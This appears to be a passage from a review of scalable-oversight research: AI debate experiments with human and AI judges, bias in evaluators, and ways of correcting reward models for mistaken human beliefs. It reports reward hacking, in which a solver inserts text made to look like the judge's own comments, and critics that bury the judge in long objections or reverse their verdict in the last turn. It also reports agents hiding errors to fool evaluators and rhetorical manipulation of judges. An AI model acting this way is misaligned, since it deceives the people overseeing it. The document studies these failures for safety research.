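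Anyone who believed every consultant would have scored 50 percent, so this result shows that participants couldn't tell good advice from bad. It doesn't show that debate is better than an adviser who is usually right, such as GPT-4 in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoid assigned positions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* because such assignments can make consultancy look artificially weak. By a rough calculation, the gap in final accuracy between Carro's two groups could also be due to chance, although the gap between their changes (up 16 points and down 2.5) is less likely to be.

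### Does the correction carry over to related questions?

A debate may correct one answer but leave the underlying belief unchanged, as when a child agrees that the Earth is round but still pictures a disc. To look for changes in the underlying belief, Carro and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 89 people in which the question after the debate covered a different part of the same topic. Someone who had read about the 1970s ban might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

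Participants were right 50.6 percent of the time before the debate and 58.4 percent afterward. The researchers conclude that the benefit transfers, but the evidence is weak. The questions before and after were different, so the later ones may have been easier. The researchers therefore compared the final 58.4 percent with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and got p = 1.0 after a strict correction for running many tests. Without the correction, p would be about 0.14, which is still not significant.

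Their other argument is that final accuracy was almost the same as when people answered the question the debate had covered (58.4 and 57.6 percent). But the uncertainty on this difference ranges from about −15 to +13 points, so the result is consistent with both full transfer and a substantial loss. People who began with the incorrect belief went from 31 to 48 percent, which is encouraging but also not significant. Debate might correct a structural assumption rather than one answer at a time, but a larger experiment is needed to show this.

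### Strong views about COVID-19

Carro's participants had little reason to care about most of the topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 skeptics. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing sources, and participants could question them over three rounds.

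| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, skeptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and skeptics both gained about 7 points from debate. The paper's summary reports 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics because it compares final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, in which judges hear only one side. The mainstream figure is larger because those judges did worse after consultancy, not because they learned more from debate. The 4.7-point difference for skeptics isn't significant (p = 0.2).

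Debate protected right answers better than it corrected confident mistakes. Among judges who began at least 70 percent confident, 13 percent of right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 27 percent after consultancy. But debate corrected only 33 percent of those judges' wrong answers, while consultancy corrected 42 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges who began less than 40 percent confident changed 62 percent of their wrong answers after a debate. An opponent may therefore stop a misleading adviser from talking people out of right answers without persuading many who are sure of a wrong one.

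### Arguments built to exploit a bias

In both experiments, the researchers gave the two sides the same kind of instructions. But a system might use any tactic that works on people to win a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tactics in debates about detective stories, where one AI system accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used early facts as an anchor for later arguments, relied on logical fallacies, used jargon, or argued at greater length. The longer version also included an extra supporting reason, so it didn't test length alone. The researchers assigned each tactic to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate its effect from that of being right.

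Each of 369 people read one debate and named the guilty suspect. Across all four tactics, verdicts shifted toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent range 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the separate tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. The data also showed no sign that the tactics differed in strength, so a developer can't use this experiment to decide which one to guard against.

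The researchers also had six AI models judge each debate in advance, and kept it only if the tactic moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tactics selected to work on AI judges, and an ordinary long or jargon-filled argument might have less effect. But training a system to win debates would also select for tactics that work on its judge.

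Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

Only 30 percent of participants who read manipulated debates could identify the manipulated side afterward. Of those who could, 48 percent had chosen that side, compared with 63 percent of the others. Noticing a tactic may have helped them resist it, or they may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. People who mentioned physical evidence in explaining their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether a checklist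 that directs judges to such evidence would help.

### Why the three experiments give different impressions

| | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Unfamiliar science and technology | Claims about COVID-19 | Who committed a fictional crime |
| Judges' earlier beliefs | Strongly favored one of the two answers | Strong views that hardly predicted answers | Not measured |
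| Debaters' instructions | Defend an assigned statement | Defend an assigned side and cite sources | Defend an assigned suspect, usually with one side using a tactic |
| Main result | Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6% | Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1% | Verdicts shifted 8.6 points toward the tactic |

Liu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the other two. It shows that a debate's outcome depends partly on presentation, but it can't show whether debate helped or harmed participants overall, because they gave no verdict beforehand. If a shift of the same size always favored the false side in Carro and colleagues' debates, final accuracy would fall from 57.6 to 49 percent, erasing about half of the improvement.

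Rahman and colleagues' experiment is a weaker test of wrong assumptions than it seems, because skeptics and mainstream judges began with almost the same accuracy. A person's general view of COVID-19 therefore barely predicted whether they would misjudge a particular claim. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people with the incorrect general belief began at 20 percent accuracy and the others at 62 percent. That belief worked much more like a structural assumption, and most of the people who held it still had the wrong answer after the debate.

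Debate may give judges facts they lack, or it may change how they interpret facts they already have. In several earlier experiments, debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text too, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than better checking. Carro and colleagues similarly suspect that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. If so, an evaluator who has all the information but assumes that some of it doesn't matter would benefit less.

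### What a jury can and cannot correct

Carro and colleagues also checked whether several judges do better than one. After collecting the verdicts, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterward. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, so that one very sure member could outvote two doubtful ones, the groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent afterward.

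Confidence-weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method in the human experiments, but the weighting added little. Compared with unweighted voting, it led two more of the 72 groups to the correct answer both before and after the debate. With either method, 14 more groups were correct after the debate than before. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate in small groups didn't help. Participants' accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

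Voting helped far less when most members began with the incorrect general belief. A simple majority vote was right 41.7 percent of the time in those groups, compared with 83.3 percent in the others. A larger jury wouldn't solve the problem, because majority voting magnifies a shared error. Suppose that after a debate, judges with the incorrect belief are right 44 percent of the time, those with the correct belief are right 70 percent of the time, and their remaining errors are independent.

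| Jury | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 3 judges, all with the correct belief | 78% |
| 3 judges, one with the correct belief | 54% |
| 3 judges, all with the incorrect belief | 41% |
| 11 judges, all with the incorrect belief | 34% |

Replacing one mistaken judge raises accuracy by 13 points, while adding eight more mistaken judges lowers it by 7. An employer who knows which belief matters can therefore recruit judges who disagree about it. But employers won't do this for an assumption nobody has thought to question, such as that a model's arithmetic can be trusted. The judges also read the same debate, so none of them sees a fact that neither side mentions, and a rhetorical tactic that works on one may work on most.

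*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes changing the rules of debate instead of the jury. A debater's opponent may overturn a small fraction, say one in a hundred, of the human judgments the debater's argument depends on, and the argument wins only if it still holds up. This rule defeats an argument that relies on one rare human mistake, because the opponent can reverse that judgment. It offers less protection against an assumption that distorts a third of all judgments, since few arguments would survive if the opponent could overturn that many. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

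### AI systems as judges

Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. When the researchers instructed models to hold the incorrect general belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6. They told each model to answer from an assigned point of view but to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so these results may show how well a model plays a role rather than how it revises a belief.

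Discussion can make a panel of AI judges less accurate when its members share the same errors. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. The accuracy of seven-member panels that mixed models and personas rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In the panels of identical models, members in the minority were much more likely than the others to change their verdict, and those who were right changed theirs more often than those who were wrong.

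Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when debate will help an AI judge. They tested five pairs of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objection as one more opinion to summarize. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition that the judge check objections resembles the one for GPT-4's research questions, which helped only if they led people to test the answer.

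The two systems can also cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the exact point on which they disagreed and allowed either to change its answer. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after this process, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate. But the method assumes that both models honestly try to find the truth, and debate is meant to work without that assumption.

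### When the debaters train to win

In the human experiments, researchers instructed the debaters but didn't train them, so the debaters had no chance to learn a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to win debates about competition mathematics. The model played both roles, solving a problem and then criticizing the solution. A weaker AI model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted a solution six times, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

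They also trained a solver without a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to include passages written to look like the judge's own comments, and by 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, peak accuracy was slightly higher (74.7 versus 72.6 percent) and accuracy stayed near the peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability is more valuable than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

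This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they could cut short a valid but complicated objection. Even with a limit, the critic used capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, argue that a misleading critic is acceptable if the solutions improve, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer.

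In training runs by Wells and colleagues, solutions also became more accurate while the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The critic had learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver can still learn from such a judge. If the judge accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, being correct still doubles the solver's chance of a reward. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would reject most correct solutions. These runs used a single random seed, so the result needs replication.

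Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to learn too. Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that stayed fixed during training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many attempts instead of training the models. They found that a fixed critic did about as well as an optimized one, and that extra rounds of debate made weaker judges harder to exploit. The two studies' methods and tasks differ too much to say which result would hold in a larger training run.

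All the judges in these training experiments were AI systems, so none of the experiments tested a person's beliefs against a debater trained to exploit them. One result still suggests how a stubborn human judge might affect training. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues based the critic's rewards on the correct answers without showing it those answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it accurately. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. If a human judge is certain that an AI tool's success rate never varies, a critic that points out the trap items will keep losing. Training would probably teach the critic to attack something else, and would not reward the solver for getting better at traps.

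## Can wrong beliefs be corrected after the labels are collected?

Once preference labels are collected, a developer can no longer train the evaluators or have them hear a debate before they judge. The developer can still change how a reward model learns from the labels. Evaluators who misjudged what an AI system did may still have known what they wanted, and a developer who knows what they got wrong can use their labels to infer what they wanted.

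In 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was grasping the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating each label as a judgment of what the evaluator believed the system did, instead of what it actually did. Those approvals would then count as approval of grasping.

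### The robot hand, worked through

Suppose only two features matter: whether the hand is grasping the ball and whether it is near the ball. Each pair in the table gives these features in that order, so (0, 1) means the hand is near the ball but not grasping it.

| Video | What happened | What the evaluator believes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Hover, front camera | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
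| Hand stays away | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Hover, side camera | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The reward model gives grasping a weight g and nearness a weight n, and adds the weights of the features present. At first the developer has only the three videos that don't use the side camera. Ordinary fitting uses what actually happened in each video, so fitting the grasp requires g + n = 1 and fitting the hover requires n = 1. The solution is n = 1 and g = 0, so the robot earns the full reward for hovering and nothing extra for grasping.

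With the believed features, the grasp and the hover both require g + n = 1. This fits g = 1 and n = 0, which is what the evaluator wants, but it also fits g = 0 and n = 1. The correction therefore removes a wrong conclusion but doesn't identify the right one. With the side camera, the evaluator sees that the hand is only hovering and gives the hover a 0, so n = 0 and g = 1.

Ordinary fitting gets much less information from the side video, because it has to fit two hovers with identical features and opposite labels. Least squares gives each feature a weight of 0.5. If nine in ten hovers come from the front camera, the weight on nearness rises to 0.9, and collecting more videos in the same proportion won't lower it.

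### What a human belief model contains

Let ξ be the full record of what the system did and o what the evaluator observes. For each feature ω, λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly the feature is really present, ε_ω(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R_ω is how much the evaluator values it. The true value of the record and the evaluator's judgment are then

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) R_ω and G_O(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) R_ω.

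Lang and Forré define a human belief model as M = (Ω, Λ, E, V). Ω is the set of features. Λ converts the values R into the true value of every record, and E converts them into the evaluator's judgment of every observation. V is the set of values that the developer considers possible. If the developer knows M and the judgments, what remains unknown about G is the ambiguity,

Amb(M) = Λ(ker E ∩ V),

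where ker E contains every change in the values that would leave all the judgments the same. Without the side camera, adding any amount t to the weight on grasping and subtracting it from the weight on nearness changes no label, but it changes the value of a hover by −t. The labels therefore leave the worth of hovering completely open.

Lang and Forré call a model complete when the ambiguity is zero. A model is complete if the true features of every record are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator attributed to the observations, though this condition is not always necessary. Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity. For example, a developer who knows that nearness has no value of its own can restrict V to weights with n = 0, and the three original videos are then enough.

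The condition also shows when no correction is possible. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, evaluators judge computer code and never notice a security flaw, so a reward that favors such flaws fits their labels as well as one that penalizes them. If one program is added in which the evaluators do spot the flaw, a developer can learn from the labels how much it matters, even though the evaluators still miss it elsewhere. Similarly, in the bridge calculations, a developer can treat approval of a wrong total as approval of a right one. But the developer can learn from the labels how bad a wrong total is only if some engineer has noticed one and marked the answer down.

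### Covering a belief model nobody knows exactly

No developer knows exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model, M̂ = (Ω̂, Λ̂, Ê, V̂), can stand in for the true one. M̂ covers M if for every v in V there is some v̂ in V̂ such that

Λ̂(v̂) = Λ(v) and Ê(v̂) = E(v).

In words, M̂ can reproduce every combination of true values and judgments that M allows. If M̂ covers the true model and is complete, any values in V̂ that reproduce the evaluator's judgments give the correct G.

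For the robot, a developer could use the features "hovering" and "grasping" instead of "near" and "grasping". Hovering would have weight n and grasping would have weight g + n, so this model covers the original. A model whose only feature is nearness doesn't cover it, because it gives a hover and a grasp the same value. Adding features makes covering more likely but can increase the ambiguity. For example, if the developer allows different weights for red and blue balls, the side camera has to film hovers over both.

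Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, to supply the features. λ̂ would be the model's internal activity while it processes the full record. ε̂ would be its internal activity while it processes only what the evaluator saw, after some change that gives it the evaluator's blind spots. The developer could instruct the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use a version from earlier in its training with less knowledge. The developer would then find weights on ε̂ that reproduce the labels and apply the same weights to λ̂ to score the full record.

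Lang and Forré consider imitating blind spots the most speculative step. A model told to think like the bridge engineer might approve the calculation while its internal activity still represents the total as wrong. The weights would then link approval to wrong totals, which is the mistake the method is meant to avoid. The proposal also assumes that a simple linear map can translate the model's internal activity into human concepts. Lang and Forré cite research on sparse autoencoders in support, but the sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues weaken that evidence. Lang and Forré report no experiments.

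### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The proposal grew out of a study of evaluators with incomplete information, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In its model, an evaluator who observes o assigns a probability B(s′ | o) to each possible course of events s′ and judges by the expected value. When the observation depends only on what happened, ordinary RLHF trains the system to maximize

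G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′),

which is how good the events s look to the evaluator rather than how good they are.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and that a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. Installing the software and leaving errors visible is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, and installing it with errors hidden is worth 0.

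An evaluator who finds nothing in the log about the installation can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 10 percent, they value such a log at −0.6. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, compared with 1 for installing openly. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

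More suspicion isn't a general solution. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. An evaluator who distrusts silence pushes the agent to print the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a student who spends the weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. They call the hidden errors deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the result. They prove that if RLHF favors a worse behavior over the best one, the favored behavior must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

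Lang and colleagues also tested a correction, using a simulated evaluator with beliefs they had specified. In four versions of the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while a method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the labels didn't determine which behavior was best. In the version that failed, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the labels couldn't distinguish the values of those two cases.

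When the evaluator's only problem is missing information, Lang and Forré propose a much simpler correction. The developer trains the reward model on what the evaluator saw instead of on the full record, and later gives it the full record to score. If the training data for a hover includes only the front camera's video, nothing in it links approval to an empty grip. This correction would not help with the bridge engineer, who had the whole page in view and chose not to add up the column.

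### Correcting for style, person and confidence

Developers can also correct for a known bias without modeling what evaluators believe. To adjust for style, they can add a term to the formula behind reward models:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B + b(s_A − s_B)),

where s measures something like length or the number of headings. They estimate b together with the scores r, then use r alone. This assumes that b measures only bias. If each point of polish usually comes with half a point of quality that r fails to capture, and evaluators give polish an undeserved weight of 1, the estimate of b will be about 1.5. Removing all of it would underrate polished answers that really are better.

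Comparing answers that have the same content but different styles avoids much of this problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models exaggerate people's taste for jargon and vagueness, then used rewritten answers to retrain those models. They chose training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then labeled the preferred answer as better than the rewritten one. They also included ordinary comparisons so that the new examples wouldn't distort the models in other ways.

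The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points.

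For lists and similar formatting, disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, and for flattery from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. The method assumes that a model's preference for the feature needs to be reduced. But the original models hadn't favored either feature more than people did, so Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Another limitation is that success was measured by agreement with people. If most evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer, a reward model that matches them perfectly will score that answer higher too.

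Another correction models each evaluator separately, which assumes that a person's leanings are stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that they can be stable. Four people labeled pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one followed from the other, and explained each choice. A program that had learned their habits identified who wrote a single label and explanation 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it averaged 50 labels and their explanations from the same person, it was right 96.4 percent of the time. Some of these habits concerned writing, such as the length of explanations, so the result doesn't show that the program detected anyone's beliefs.

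Even a perfect model of individual differences can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If every evaluator overrates the bridge calculation by 3 points, their scores look like those of accurate evaluators judging a calculation that deserves 3 points more. To detect the shared error, the developer needs some answers of known quality, such as bridge calculations with a planted error.

Weighting labels by confidence assumes that people are less sure when they are wrong. If evaluators are right as often as they expect to be and make independent errors, the best weight for someone with confidence p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. One evaluator who is 90 percent sure then outvotes two who are 60 percent sure, by 2.2 to 0.8. Weighting votes by confidence added little among Carro and colleagues' debate judges. It could do harm where a shared assumption makes people confident in a wrong answer, as when Recchia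 and colleagues' freelancers became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

### When the model of the evaluator is wrong

A developer who corrects labels relies on assumptions about the evaluator, and these can also be false. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone can't test all of them. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior π:

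p(R) = π.

Any reward can explain any behavior if it is paired with the right planner, the process that turns wants into choices. An evaluator who approves of the hovering hand may want a grasp and misread the video, want the hand near the ball and read the video correctly, or want the ball left alone and always pick the video they like least. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple and predicts the same behavior.

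Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the developer has to add assumptions that can't be learned from observation. Some are easy to accept, such as that evaluators try to pick the better answer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. It is harder to know what a particular evaluator noticed. The side camera resolved the ambiguity in the robot example only because we assumed that evaluators see correctly from the side. To check what an evaluator noticed, a developer could add a question to the form, such as "Did the hand touch the ball?", and use the answer as the believed feature.

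A model of the evaluator will rarely be exactly right, so the effect of small errors matters too. Suppose a slightly different front camera leaves evaluators 95 percent sure that a hovering hand is grasping, and they score it 0.95. A developer who knows how sure the evaluators are can work out that g = 1 and n = 0. A developer who thinks the evaluators are 90 percent sure gets g = 0.5 and n = 0.5. With the side camera, evaluators are certain that the hand isn't grasping, and a developer who makes the same five-point error there gets g = 1.05 and n = −0.05. Lang and colleagues prove that when the labels leave no ambiguity, a small error about the evaluator's beliefs causes a limited error in the inferred values. But the limit allows large errors when the evaluator's beliefs hardly differ between the cases the developer needs to tell apart.

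Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the same question for systems that infer what people want from watching them act. Their first result is discouraging. When actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose wants it gets badly wrong. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues changed the behavior only at the exact actions in the data, and they think real people are unlikely to be like that. Under a further condition, they prove that

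expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behavior and the model's prediction, and c is a positive constant from the condition. Roughly, the condition requires that an action which becomes less attractive as some reward rises doesn't become attractive again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it, and warn that a developer who relies on the bound in such a case could be badly wrong without knowing it.

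Ordinary RLHF doesn't model the evaluator, so in effect it assumes that evaluators believe exactly what happened. Lang and Forré show that it then learns the evaluator's judgments, mistakes included. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found that wrongly treating people as approximately rational damaged reward inference much more than irrationality did when the system knew what type of irrationality it was. A rough model of evaluators' mistakes may therefore be better than none, if it is less wrong than the assumption it replaces.

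### Tests with people

Hong and colleagues had ten people play a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were skilled would misjudge where they wanted to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gradually shifted the assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot toward this imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more accurate. But the researchers knew which changes would make the model more accurate, and a developer who revises a model of evaluators usually doesn't.

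Corrections for style have already been tested on working reward models and real human preferences, but they address only features a developer has identified. For belief models, Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, and comparing the result with ordinary RLHF while varying how much of what happened the evaluators see. A test with people could use code with planted flaws. Evaluators would label each program and record which flaws they thought it had. One reward model would learn from the actual flaws and another from the recorded ones, and the researchers would compare how well each ranked new programs with known flaws.
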